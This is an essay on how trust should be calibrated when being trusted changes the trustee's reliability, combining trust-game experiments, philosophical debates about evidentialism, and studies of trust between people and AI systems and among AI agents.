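In *Willingness to trust is reduced by loneliness and paranoia* (Bellucci, Keramati and colleagues, 2025), 54 participants, 29 of whom had a psychotic disorder, played 20 rounds with each of three partners. In each round they had £10 and could send any part of it to the partner, who received three times the amount sent and returned some of it. The participants thought their partners were people, but a computer program decided how much to return, so the researchers controlled one side of the relationship completely.

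The program began by returning between 1 and 1.5 times what the participant had sent. It raised this range by 0.05 whenever the participant sent more than before, or kept sending the full £10, until it was returning 1.6 times the amount. If the participant sent less, it lowered the range, but it never returned less than the participant had sent. So nobody could lose money by trusting, and someone who always sent £10 would get back £16 a round from the thirteenth round at the latest.

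Lonelier and more paranoid participants sent less to partners who were returning a lot. Based on their model, the researchers suggested that people generally learned quite accurately what to expect, but that lonelier participants acted on those expectations differently. Lonelier participants were more willing to trust overall, but they tended to send either everything or nothing, and they cut back more sharply when returns fell.

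Some of those falls were due to chance. The program picked each repayment at random from its current range, so a smaller repayment would often follow an unusually generous one. If a participant took the smaller one as a betrayal and sent less, the program's later repayments would fall, which would seem to confirm the participant's suspicion. Bellucci and colleagues think that a human partner might also find such erratic behaviour untrustworthy, but they didn't test this. They also can't show that loneliness caused the pattern, because they had only 54 participants and measured their loneliness without changing it.

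### Why starting small can be rational

*Normal acts of irrational trust* (Weber, Malhotra and Murnighan, 2005) describes a common expectation that trust grows through careful, repeated dealings that go well. The economist Joel Watson (1999, 2002) showed why building trust this way can be a good strategy. In his models, neither partner knows whether the other wants a lasting partnership or would rather cheat and leave. If the stakes start low enough and rise slowly enough, two cooperative partners can begin working together even if they are very suspicious of each other at first.

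The speed matters because a cheat can wait. Suppose the baker thinks that only 40% of new cafés are honest. He gains the value of a deal if the café honours it and loses twice that if it cheats. A first deal of £100 would on average bring him

0.4 × £100 − 0.6 × £200 = −£80,

while a first deal of £10 would bring him −£8. Now suppose that a dishonest owner gains the value of the deal by cheating and nothing by honouring it, and that there is a 20% chance that the café closes before the next deal. If the next deal is £100, waiting for it is worth 0.8 × £100 = £80 to her. She will therefore behave perfectly with the £10 and then take the £100. If the next deal is only £12, waiting is worth £9.60, so she will take the £10 now.

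As long as each deal is less than 25% bigger than the last, a dishonest café does best by cheating on the first deal, when the baker has the least to lose. He can then expect to recover his £8 over the next three deals, because any café that honoured the first deal is honest. But honest cafés have to be patient, because if the deals grow by 20% each time, it takes 13 increases to get from £10 to more than £100.

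Experiments broadly support the idea of starting with small stakes and raising them gradually. James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson (2006) had pairs play two rounds of a game in which each player could gain by cheating the other, and varied how the money at stake was divided between the rounds. Pairs did best when more of it was in the second round. Maoliang Ye and colleagues (2020) tested groups in which everyone had to contribute for a project to succeed. Groups whose required contributions rose gradually were more successful at the highest level than groups that started there or started low and then jumped.

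### When a small step shows too little trust

Watson assumes that each partner's trustworthiness is fixed, so small stakes only reveal it. But someone who responds to being trusted may behave worse because the stakes start small. Suppose a baker gives a café owner a tiny credit limit, and she concludes that he is only 30% confident in her. A generous limit would have made her think he was 80% confident. If each point of perceived confidence adds at most a third of a point to her reliability, as the laboratory results suggest, the tiny limit could make her up to 17 points less reliable. The baker would then learn accurately, and at little cost, only how she behaves when he shows little trust.

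The small deal could also make her look better than she is, because she has little to gain by cheating on it. So the baker would have to know whether she cares more about the money or about his opinion of her before he could tell which way to correct his estimate.

Some evidence suggests that hesitant trust gets a weaker response. Madan Pillutla, Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan (2003) found that trustees tended to return money more generously when the trustor had sent all or most of hers than when she had held much of it back. This may be partly because large transfers are bigger favours and leave more to share. In Bruni and Tufano's experiment, too, the untrustworthy trustees who responded well had received all five tokens from a trustor who knew their record.

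Weber and colleagues think trust sometimes begins with a bigger risk than the evidence seems to justify. People who depend heavily on someone want to believe he is trustworthy, so they may take a large risk early. If he reciprocates, the relationship develops faster than it would have through cautious steps. But he may exploit them instead, and their dependence makes it hard for them to judge him well.

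A trustor might get some of the benefits of both approaches by keeping the stakes low without hedging. The baker could deliver a single day's bread on credit, without a deposit or a reminder, and let the owner see that he expects her to pay. He risks only one day's bread, but within that limit he trusts her completely. He could also start every new café with the same small order, so that the owner has no reason to take its size personally. No experiment directly supports either suggestion, since the studies of rising stakes didn't measure how much people felt trusted, and most studies of perceived confidence kept the stakes the same.

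Existing research suggests starting small when cheats are common or a loss would be hard to bear, provided the stakes can rise gradually. A bigger first step makes more sense when the trustor could bear the loss and has some reason to think the other person cares about being trusted. The parents in McGeer's example may be in that position, because they know their teenagers well and can probably tolerate a messy house.

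### Recovery after a breach

Starting small limits how much a party can lose from a breach, but it doesn't make the breach easier to forgive. Robert Lount and colleagues (2008) had people play a repeated game with a partner who let them down at the start, after five rounds, after ten rounds or not at all. A breach at the start severely damaged cooperation, and the damage lasted. Later breaches reduced cooperation only briefly, although some distrust resurfaced near the end. An honest café owner who forgets to pay her first small bill may therefore lose the baker's trust for good, when he would have overlooked the same mistake a year later.

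Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow (2006) found that trust could recover well after the other player broke it, if he then behaved reliably for several rounds. A promise to do better sped up the recovery. But when the other player had also lied about what he would do, trust never fully recovered, even after a promise, an apology and a run of good behaviour. Like the one-shot trust games, this experiment provides little evidence about how long a marriage or a business partnership takes to recover.

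How people explain a breach of trust also affects what will repair it. Peter Kim and colleagues (2004) showed participants a job interview with an accountant who had been accused of filing an incorrect tax return. If the accusation was that she didn't know the rules, apologising restored more trust than denying it. If the accusation was that she had done it on purpose, denial worked better, unless evidence of guilt emerged later. This is probably because people see one mistake as something anyone might make, but see one deliberate fraud as a sign of bad character, which an apology would confirm.

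Often nobody can tell whether a breach was deliberate. If the baker and the owner each copy what the other did last, a single accident can set off an endless series of reprisals. The baker delivers late because of his van, so she pays late, so he delivers late again. If each of them overlooks one failure in three at random, each failure has a 2/3 chance of drawing a reprisal, and an accident leads to only two reprisals on average.

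Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber (2012) tested this in a repeated game in which a computer sometimes changed a player's move at random, so players couldn't be sure whether their partner had meant to let them down. When the rewards for cooperating were high enough, the successful players tended not to retaliate after a first failure, and many of those who did retaliate tried to cooperate again later. Forgiveness can also go too far. A baker who overlooks every late payment gives the owner no reason to pay on time, unless she cares about his trust for its own sake.

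## Whether trust should follow the evidence when it affects the outcome

A baker may overlook a café owner's late payment because her record suggests she will pay next time, or because he thinks his continued trust will make her pay. If his trust does affect whether she pays, he may not be able to decide what to do by the usual standard of trusting her as far as she is reliable.

### Does calibration give an answer?

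The problem can take the form of a short argument:

1. Trust should match the trustee's reliability.
2. Trust can match only a reliability that does not depend on the trust.
3. When someone responds to trust, their reliability does depend on it.
4. The standard therefore can't tell anyone how much to trust such a person.

Trust can match an agent's reliability even when the trust produces that reliability, and it does so at every resting point. Similarly, if a critic predicts that a restaurant will be full on Saturday, and it fills up because people read her column, her prediction was still right.

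A weaker form of the argument does work, because if a response curve has several resting points, the standard doesn't determine which one to pick. Such curves may be uncommon, since none of the three fitted to the Oxford experiment has more than one. But the daughter's parents face this problem, because they could be right at either 50% or 80%.

How the daughter would respond to each level of trust doesn't depend on what her parents decide this weekend, so they can gather evidence about it before they leave. This evidence would help them predict the result of either choice, but they would still have to choose.

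Matching trust to reliability is hard to fault as a standard for beliefs. If parents are 80% confident that a girl will keep order, and she would do so only half the time even when trusted that much, they are mistaken. But the standard doesn't help people choose between two beliefs that would each be correct if they held it.

### Trust as a belief about trustworthiness

Simpson (2023), in *The Value of Trust*, quotes Hardin's remark that "I trust you" and "I believe you are trustworthy" are equivalent. It follows that only evidence can justify trust, a view that philosophers call evidentialism. According to *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, Hardin thinks that people who trust on other grounds repeat the mistake in Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because they would gain so much if God exists, but the prospect of that gain is not evidence that God exists.

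The comparison with Pascal is misleading when trust affects the outcome. Believing in God doesn't make God exist, but the parents' belief in their daughter may make her more reliable. If they cite this effect, their reason bears on whether she will behave, as Hardin requires. They would make Pascal's mistake if they believed in her only because doubting her would spoil their weekend.

In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, the philosopher Karen Jones accepts that trust fits only trustworthy people, much as fear fits only dangerous things, but denies that this settles when trust is justified. Suppose a traveller hands his luggage to a stranger with no reason to think that she is honest or that his trust would make her so. If she happens to be honest, his trust fits her but is still unjustified. Jones leaves open whether someone could be justified in trusting an untrustworthy person in the hope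 of improving him.

Hardin could reply that a useful mistake is still a mistake. If a child's fear of a harmless spider keeps her away from the medicine cupboard, her parents may be glad of it, but she is still wrong about the spider. This reply works when trust stays misplaced, but it is weaker when being trusted makes someone trustworthy, since the person trusted may deserve the trust by the time it matters.

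Carter gives a reason to judge trust by what happens later. He argues that a trustor aims for the trustee's trustworthiness to lead him to do what she trusts him to do, not merely for him to be trustworthy. If a trustworthy borrower repays a loan only because a third party threatens him, the lender gets her money, but her trust has still not achieved its aim. On this view, the parents' trust should be judged by how their daughter behaves on Saturday night and why, even if she became trustworthy only when they left on Friday.

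Carter also distinguishes success from skill. Someone who naively trusts the only honest person in a village of tricksters succeeds by luck. When parents successfully leave their daughter in charge because they understand how she responds to trust, their success is at least partly due to skill.

### Evidence about how the trustee responds

Simpson defends a milder evidentialism than Hardin's. He thinks trust should normally follow evidence of trustworthiness, and that the main exception is when people need to repair trust after a betrayal. He starts from the fact that trust helps people get things done only if they trust the right people.

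Trust also expresses respect. If you ask a passer-by the way to the station, thank her, and then ask the person next to her, you insult her. Simpson argues that trust usually does more for relationships when it follows the evidence, because people normally expect this from those who trust them, even though respect might seem a reason to trust people beyond the evidence. He also thinks that our practices of trust help to make people trustworthy. An employer who trusted all her staff equally, whatever they had done, would give them less reason to build a good record. The effect of trust on behaviour can therefore be a reason to follow the evidence.

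An evidentialist can deal with trust-responsive people by using a wider range of evidence. The parents should consider how their daughter has behaved so far and how she would behave if they trusted her more, less, or in a different way.

Even arguments for trusting strangers seem to depend on evidence of this kind. Faulkner (2017), in *The Problem of Trust*, makes this point about Pettit's argument from esteem. A trustor who knows nothing about someone's motives can't tell whether he wants her good opinion more than other things.

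Faulkner makes a similar objection to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued that it is rational to be disposed to cooperate with other cooperative people. Cheats can learn to look cooperative, so whether it is safe to cooperate with a stranger depends on how common cheats are, which people can learn only from experience.

Also counting how a person responds to being trusted as evidence may seem to turn trust into a kind of engineering. Hieronymi argues that if you believe a friend only because her statements have usually been accurate, you are treating her like a good thermometer. Parents who record how their daughter responds when they trust her more or less may seem to be treating her the same way.

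But Hieronymi also suggests a way to expect a response without treating someone as an instrument. A person who intends to go to a lecture tomorrow usually expects to be there because she has reasons to go, such as that the speaker is a friend, and assumes she will act on them. She doesn't usually predict it from her attendance record. Hieronymi tentatively suggests that a trustor thinks about the trustee in much the same way. She considers his reasons, perhaps above all the reason her reliance gives him, and assumes he is the sort of person who will act on it. The parents in McGeer's example can therefore expect their daughter to look after the house because they are counting on her. But they still need grounds for assuming that she acts on such reasons, and they have little evidence that she does.

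### With a warning or without one

Suppose the trustor in the basic trust game has a job to give someone. She can hand it over with or without a warning that she will be looking for mistakes. As before, she gets 150 if he does the job properly and nothing if he doesn't, and she can make 100 by keeping the job herself. The figures for his reliability are invented.

| What she does | Chance that he comes through | Her average return |
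|---|---|---|
| Hands it over with a warning | 60% | 90 |
| Hands it over with plain trust | 72% | 108 |
| Keeps the job | – | 100 |

The two-thirds threshold falls between the two levels of reliability, so she should hand the job over, but without the warning.

Now suppose she has always warned people. Of the last hundred people she gave jobs to, 60 came through. She concludes that people are 60% reliable, works out that handing over a job brings in only 90, and starts keeping the jobs herself. Her records are accurate and her arithmetic is correct, but she is losing 8 on every job. Another thousand records of people she had warned wouldn't reveal the mistake.

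She doesn't have to be certain that plain trust works better before she tries it. Let q be the probability that leaving out the warning would raise his reliability to 72%, and suppose that otherwise it would stay at 60%. Plain trust then brings her on average

108q + 90(1 − q) = 90 + 18q,

which is more than 100 if q is above about 56%.

The laboratory results suggest that a gain of 12 points is a lot to expect. If each point of perceived confidence adds at most a third of a point to reliability, leaving out the warning would have to raise his estimate of her confidence by at least 36 points. An insulting warning might make that much difference, but a routine reminder probably wouldn't.

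She could test the effect by deciding at random whom to warn. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, she would need about 240 jobs with a warning and 240 without. A large company could run this test, but parents with one daughter could not. They would have to rely on what they know of her and on other people's experience, which may not apply to her.

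This is a serious practical limit on the wider evidentialism, but ignoring the response doesn't avoid it. A trustor who uses her old records to predict what would happen without a warning assumes that the warning makes no difference, and she has no more evidence for that than for the opposite.

The example also shows that practical reasons can influence trust without replacing evidence. The trustor leaves out the warning because that serves her interests better than giving it, and once she has left it out, the evidence supports 72% confidence. This works because she can leave out a warning whatever she privately thinks. If the trustee could tell how confident she really was, she would have to change her mind as well as her behaviour.

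### Deciding to trust and coming to believe

Holton thought that people can decide to trust someone without first believing that the person is trustworthy. *The Practical Rationality of Trust* makes the same point with his example of a shopkeeper and an employee who has a criminal conviction. The shopkeeper has other options, so she can really decide whether to trust the employee with the till.

Holton also thought that a decision to trust can lead to belief. Hieronymi discusses his example of an accused friend who asks you to trust her when she says she is innocent. She wants you to believe her, not just to act as if she were innocent or give her the benefit of the doubt. Holton answers that you can decide to trust her to speak honestly and knowledgeably, and that you will come to believe what she says as a result.

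Hieronymi replies that this belief would be unstable. If you decided to trust your friend only because friends should trust each other, you would know that your belief in her innocence had nothing to do with whether she was innocent. You would see that you had no grounds for the belief and, if you were rational, you would lose it.

Hieronymi's objection rests on an account of what reasons for belief are. To believe something is to have settled whether it is true. The fact that a belief would be kind or useful helps settle a different question, whether the belief would be good to have. If you are convinced that it would be, you may wish you had the belief, or try to acquire it, but you won't yet have it. The same is true of useful doubts. Hieronymi observes that people about to take a risk on someone often tell themselves he will probably let them down, hoping it will hurt less if he does.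 They usually fail to convince themselves, because wanting to avoid pain is no reason to expect betrayal.

This is a good objection to Holton's example, because nothing you believe now can change what your friend did. It applies less well to the daughter. If her parents became confident in her and later asked where their confidence came from, they could still keep it, because it helps make her reliable, and that is the kind of reason Hieronymi accepts.

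But this doesn't explain how the parents can become confident. Before they make up their minds, they know only that she will probably behave if they are confident and may well misbehave if they aren't. This supports whichever attitude parents already have, whether confidence or doubt.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

In *The Will to Believe* (1896), William James replied to the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who had argued in 1877 that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James thought this rule was absurd where "faith in a fact can help create the fact". He gave the example of someone who won't assume that a new acquaintance likes him until he has proof, and who therefore seems cold and may never get it. In another example, a few robbers loot a whole train because they can count on one another, while each passenger expects that if he resists, he will be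 shot before anyone else joins in. If the passengers all believed that the others would stand up with them, they would all stand up, and nobody would try to rob trains.

James allowed people to believe without sufficient evidence only when they face an important choice that they can't avoid and that evidence can't settle. The trustor who always warns people might be able to settle her question with a test, so she couldn't use James's argument to avoid running one.

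The philosopher David Velleman argued in *Epistemic Freedom* (1989) that people have a similar freedom about their own actions. For example, a diner choosing between soup and salad may conclude that she will have the soup or that she will have the salad. She doesn't need evidence beforehand for either conclusion, because she knows that whichever one she reaches will be true.

Berislav Marušić considers harder cases in *Evidence and Agency* (2015), such as a man who resolves to quit smoking although he knows that most people who try fail. Marušić argues that if quitting is up to him, the man can rationally base his belief that he will quit on his reasons for quitting rather than on a statistical prediction.

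A trustor has much less freedom than the diner or the smoker, because someone else decides what happens. The parents can't make their daughter keep the house in order by concluding that she will. Their confidence raises the chance from 50% to 80%, so they could justifiably be 80% confident in her, but not certain.

Hilary Greaves (2013), in *Epistemic Decision Theory*, asks whether people should adopt a belief because it will be accurate once they have it. In one of her examples, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. If we measure inaccuracy by the average squared difference between his confidence x and the result (1 for success and 0 for failure), it is

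x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x).

This is 0.25 if he is 50% confident, 0.16 if he is 80% confident, and zero if he is certain of either success or failure. If accuracy were all that mattered, both certainties would be equally good, but only certainty of success would get him across.

Aiming for accuracy can favour distrust. Suppose a boy is 50% reliable if his parents show confidence in him and 10% reliable if they show suspicion. Parents who estimated his reliability correctly would have an average squared error of 0.25 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. Parents who cared only about accuracy would show suspicion, because he is easier to predict when he nearly always misbehaves.

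In another of Greaves's examples, Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out. If she is certain that there is one, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out. By believing something obviously false about one child, she could be certain and right about the other ten. Her total squared error would be 1, compared with an average of 2.5 if she believed her eyes. Most people think she should believe her eyes anyway, which suggests that improving the overall accuracy of one's beliefs isn't always a good reason to adopt a belief.

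Self-fulfilling trust doesn't require this kind of bargain. If parents are 80% confident in their daughter, and their confidence makes her 80% reliable, they have no false belief about her. But a father who persuaded himself that last month's party never happened, so that he could trust her more sincerely, would be making the same bargain as Emily.

### Moral reasons and the limits of evidence

If two beliefs are both self-fulfilling, the choice between them has to rest on something other than accuracy. McGeer and Pettit hold that moral considerations may guide trust where the evidence leaves room. McGeer's example is Dorothea in *Middlemarch*, who stands by Lydgate while her friends wait for proof. Others have gone further. Simpson reports that Horsburgh thought distrust so discouraging that people have a general duty to trust, though other duties can outweigh it. D. O. Thomas thought people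 ought to trust their friends simply because they are friends.

An evidentialist can object that being uncertain how reliable someone is doesn't entitle us to pick the estimate we prefer. Suppose the parents' evidence suggests that their daughter's reliability is between 55% and 75%, and favours no part of that range. A fair estimate would then be 65%, and loving her is no reason to raise it to 75%.

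This is right about the estimate, but moral reasons can still affect what the parents do. With the payoffs from the trust game, leaving a 65% reliable daughter in charge is worth 97.5 on average, and staying is worth 100. They may reasonably decide that showing her respect is worth the 2.5 they expect to lose. If she were only 20% reliable, they would expect to lose 70 by leaving, and they would need a much stronger moral reason.

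When two levels of trust are stable, the trustor has more room to let moral reasons decide between them. She could do so without making a mistake about the trustee, because either belief would be accurate if she held it.

Moral reasons can also count against trusting someone. Simpson imagines a political alliance with Claire Underwood, the ruthless politician in the television series *House of Cards*. Trusting her might help bring about a worthwhile policy, but a decent colleague might still hesitate, because trusting her would treat her as an honourable partner and gloss over what she has done to other people.

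Simpson's most extreme case of trust beyond the evidence comes from Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*. Bishop Myriel takes in Jean Valjean, a former convict, who steals his silver. When the police bring Valjean back, the bishop denies that there was a theft, gives him the candlesticks as well, and reminds him of a promise to become honest, which Valjean never made. Valjean had just repaid kindness with theft, so the bishop had good evidence against trusting him. Simpson thinks that nobody could have demanded such trust of the bishop, though it made Valjean's redemption possible. It also helped that the bishop was risking his own silver.

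### Choosing the higher resting point

Suppose a trustor knows that someone's response curve is the steep one described earlier, which has stable points at about 3% and 97%. She is 45% confident in him. If she just adjusts her trust after each outcome, she will end up at the lower point. At every step she will follow the evidence about how he has behaved but ignore what she knows about how he would behave if she trusted him more.

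Evidentialism, at least in its wider form, therefore doesn't require her to let her trust decline. She could give him an important job without any checks, so that he believes she is almost certain of him. If he does believe this, he will be about 97% reliable, and once she knows he believes it, she will have evidence for being that confident. This won't work if he can tell that she has doubts. Also, knowing that a belief would be true if she held it may not be enough to make her hold it.

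The choice is open to her only if the higher resting point exists and her own trust can bring him to it. Evidence that he stays unreliable however much people trust him would rule out the choice. Evidence that he responds to how people in general treat him, as the workers in Coate and Loury's model do, would also rule it out, because she can't change that alone.

Usually she would be unsure. Let r be the probability that full trust would make him 97% reliable, and suppose that otherwise he would be 3% reliable. Trusting him fully is worth on average

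145.5r + 4.5(1 − r) = 4.5 + 141r,

which is more than the 100 she gets by withholding if r is above about 68%. So for a single job, she needs fairly good evidence that the higher resting point is really there. If she has ten such jobs to give out, and would stop trusting him after his first failure, r only needs to be above about 20%. She would lose about 100 if she were wrong about him, but gain about 400 on average if she were right.

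A good result might still mislead her into thinking that her trust has made the man trustworthy. In *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*, the philosopher Mark Alfano writes that trust can lead people to become trustworthy or at least to simulate trustworthiness. If the man is only simulating it, he may do well on all ten jobs and still betray her when more is at stake.

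## Trust calibration between people and AI systems

A calculator gives the same answer to someone who trusts it as to someone who checks every sum on paper. Its response curve is flat, so the ordinary standard of calibration works. The same is true of an AI system that never changes and gets no sign of how much its users trust it. Many AI systems differ because they learn from users or react to what users tell them.

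Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, doubt that people trust robots at all. They argue that trust between people is mutual, allows for betrayal and entitles each side to make claims on the other. A robot can disappoint its owner but can't betray her, so she may only be relying on it. This rules out some of the ways trust affects people, since a robot that doesn't care what anyone thinks of it can't respond to esteem as Pettit's bus driver does. But a machine's reliability can still depend on how confident people are in it, even if it can't betray them.

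### Fixed tools and careless users

Trust in a fixed tool can still change the person using it. Suppose an AI system drafts contracts correctly 90% of the time, and a lawyer who reads each draft carefully catches 80% of the faulty ones. Together they get 98% right. If months of good drafts lead her to skim, and she then catches only 20%, they get 92% right, although the system hasn't changed. A better system could even lead to more errors. If a new version is 95% reliable and she stops reading the drafts, 95% of contracts will be right, down from 98% when she read the old version's drafts carefully.

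She could be perfectly calibrated throughout, since she may know exactly how often the system makes mistakes. She also needs to know how her confidence affects her reading.

*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) provides some evidence on how people react when a system gets worse. Fifteen people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, while software estimated how much they trusted it, mainly from whether they accepted its answers. A hidden researcher sometimes made the answers worse. In 16 of 25 cases, the trust estimate didn't change. When the software judged that someone was too trusting and responded only with a standard warning to check the output, the estimate stayed the same 21 times out of 26.

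This suggests that people overlook many faults, but not that trust made them do so. The researchers didn't compare trusting users with suspicious ones, and some of the faults may have been too small to matter.

### Systems that learn from their users

Users' trust can change a system that learns from them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a group of people who consult a language model that learns from their opinions. Each person also has some evidence of their own. The language model's answers partly reflect what the group told it earlier, but people treat it as an independent source, so they count the same evidence twice. They become more confident, the language model learns from their greater confidence, and the cycle repeats.

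Let N − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the model gives to each user's opinion, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the model's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's opinion as being as trustworthy as one's own. Each time a piece of evidence goes round the loop, its total weight among the users is multiplied by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the multiplier is 0.25 and the echoes fade. With both weights at 0.12, it is 1.44, so old evidence counts for more each round and new observations can't outweigh it. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group ends up with the truth if the multiplier is 1 or less. If it is more than 1, the group becomes certain of something false, and chance errors in the early observations determine which false belief it adopts. The baker and the café owner had a similar tipping point, where their reactions to each other's loss of trust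 became strong enough to be self-reinforcing.

In this model, trusting the system makes it less reliable, because the more users defer to it, the less independent information their opinions contain. Users may not notice the decline, because the system's output matches their opinions.

The result depends on nobody correcting for the echo and on the system giving each user a weight that doesn't shrink as the group grows. If the system averaged users' opinions, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), the multiplier would be λ₂, and false beliefs would lock in only if people trusted the system more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group.

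They also simulated 100 users with a small language model. A second copy of the model, posing as an expert, read all their opinions and sent back a summary. On each of four controversial topics, the group moved close to one extreme. But the simulated users were told how much to trust the expert, and they received no new evidence about the world that might have corrected them.

The evidence from real users is weaker. In about 838,000 conversations with versions of ChatGPT, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downward after each of three model updates, on the study's main measure. But over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures suggested a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. Ideas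 can also become less varied without becoming false, and the conversations don't show how much anyone trusted the model.

### When the machine has to trust people too

An AI system that works with people also has to estimate how reliable they are. *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that instructs its driver and takes over in dangerous situations. To know when to take over, the car has to predict whether the driver will follow its instructions.

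They define one party's trust in another as a belief about how trustworthy the other is towards them. Mutual trust is appropriate when both beliefs are correct:

car's trust in driver = driver's trustworthiness towards car

driver's trust in car = car's trustworthiness towards driver

The car also has to estimate the driver's trust in it, because a driver who trusts the car is more likely to follow its instructions. And it needs a measure of its own trustworthiness to determine whether she trusts it too much or too little.

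If the car's instructions are right 95% of the time whatever happens, the only solution is for the driver to be 95% confident in the car and for the car to expect what a driver with that confidence would do. But suppose the car adapts to her. If it expects her to follow instructions, it gives early, detailed ones that are right 95% of the time. Otherwise, it gives only late, simple warnings that are right 60% of the time. She follows 90% of its instructions if she is highly confident in it and 40% if she isn't.

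| | Driver's confidence in car | Car's reliability | Car's confidence in driver | Driver's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | 95% | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Low trust | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |

Both rows satisfy both equations. The definition therefore still applies when trustworthiness responds to trust but, like ordinary calibration, it does not determine which row to choose.

Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest that the car might also change its own trustworthiness, or how the driver perceives it. If she is 60% confident in a car that is 95% reliable, it could explain its instructions until she trusts it more. It could also become less reliable until it reached 60%, which would satisfy the equations equally well. A designer has to add another goal, such as arriving safely, to rule out the second option.

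Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*, describe the whole feedback loop, in which a machine's trust in a person affects which tasks it gives her. Those tasks affect her trust in the machine and how she works, which changes the machine's estimate of her trustworthiness. They propose a study in which a person and a robot would rescue victims in a simulated disaster, with the robot taking the jobs its partner likes least. Since there is no ground truth for a person's trustworthiness, they would judge the system by team performance and by the person's satisfaction and trust.

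That would help a designer choose between the high-trust and low-trust rows, but the robot could still make the shop manager's mistake. If it stops giving someone a job, it won't find out if she improves. The proposed study partly deals with this by letting the person change the allocation before a second mission.

A developer can also set a machine's trust directly, which nobody can do with a person's. *TrustMI* (2026) reports that changing a language model's internal activity can raise or lower its trust in users, and also affects how it handles harmful requests and hidden malicious instructions. In *Social Priors* (2026), descriptions of AI users affected how much models trusted and cooperated with them.

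### What should trust match?

Calibrating trust requires a figure for the system's reliability, and a poorly chosen figure can make sensible users look badly calibrated. Ding and colleagues started every session by rating the chatbot's trustworthiness at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a broad test of knowledge. Users' own trust, scored from a questionnaire, averaged 0.658. Since any gap above 0.08 counted as a mismatch, all 15 people counted as under-trusting the chatbot before they had asked it anything. To avoid this, a user would have had to average more than 6 out of 7 on the questionnaire.

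The researchers recognise this as a design fault. They recommend starting from evidence about the task, or withholding judgement until there is some.

They also found that correcting the chatbot's answers narrowed the gap between the user's trust and the chatbot's rating in all six attempts with over-trusting users, while adding explanations narrowed it in only one of four. Corrections worked by raising the rating towards the user's trust. This is a sensible way to fix over-trust, but the result was almost guaranteed because a researcher assigned the ratings and counted each correction as evidence in the chatbot's favour.

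Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that calibration suits "small-world" problems, where the options and goals are clear, and that researchers wrongly apply it to "large-world" problems, where people are still working out what they want. In their example, a hiker asks an app which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The app correctly recommends the shorter one, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and hurts her head. She was right to trust the app about distance, but shelter mattered too.

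They also point out that calibration needs a stable reference point, and that an AI system may change the beliefs, preferences or goals by which its user judges it. Suppose a man asks an AI system for career advice every week. At first he wants more time with his children and finds its advice poor. A year later he wants a promotion, partly because the system kept praising ambition, and he thinks the same advice is excellent. The system has become more reliable by his new standard.

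By contrast, the daughter's parents want the house in order both before and after they trust her, and what changes is her behaviour. A user's satisfaction score can rise because the adviser has improved or because the user's goals have changed, and we can't tell which from the score alone. The man could write down his goals before he starts and judge the advice by them later, but he may have good reasons to change them.

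One reply to Benk and Sokol is that researchers only need a more precise theory, with a stated value for each outcome and a best possible decision to compare against. Benk and Sokol answer that such a theory works only once the problem has been settled. They are right that good calibration doesn't guarantee a good decision, but they go too far in suggesting that calibration requires someone who can judge whether each answer is correct. A hiker can learn over many trips how often the routes an app calls safe turn out to be safe, even if she never learns what would have happened on the other path.

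### Trust between AI agents

AI agents increasingly work in teams, where they have to decide how much to check each other. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures this with a game in which four agents try to escape a room. Each knows the answer to one of four arithmetic puzzles, and the team escapes if someone volunteers the right combination of answers. A wrong combination kills the volunteer, and if nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random. An agent can pay a coin to solve a teammate's puzzle itself, so not paying is a sign of trust.

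Three of the agents ran on the same language model, and the fourth followed a script. Chen compared agents with no memory to agents whose memory held a long run of games in which the scripted teammate was always right.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | Checks per game with memory of a reliable teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
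| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 |

The four larger models learned to check much less, but the reduction wasn't always specific to the scripted teammate. Claude Sonnet aimed about 24% of its checks at that teammate with or without memory, so it seems to have learned to trust the whole team.

Claude Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at a teammate that had failed twice in a row, compared with 24% when the two failures were four games apart. Too much checking was also dangerous. In games with an unreliable teammate, 99% of deaths among Gemini Flash agents happened because nobody volunteered. The game is designed to penalize hesitation, so this doesn't mean that more trust would be safer elsewhere.

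The scripted teammate was equally reliable however often the others checked it, so the experiment tests only how trustors behave, not how a teammate responds to being trusted. Replacing the script with a model that could see how often the others checked it would show whether checking made the model more or less careful.

### Does telling a model that it is trusted make it more reliable?

Language models learn from human writing, which often describes people living up to someone's trust or resenting being watched. A model might therefore respond to expressions of trust in a similar way, whether or not it feels anything. No published experiment seems to have isolated this effect.

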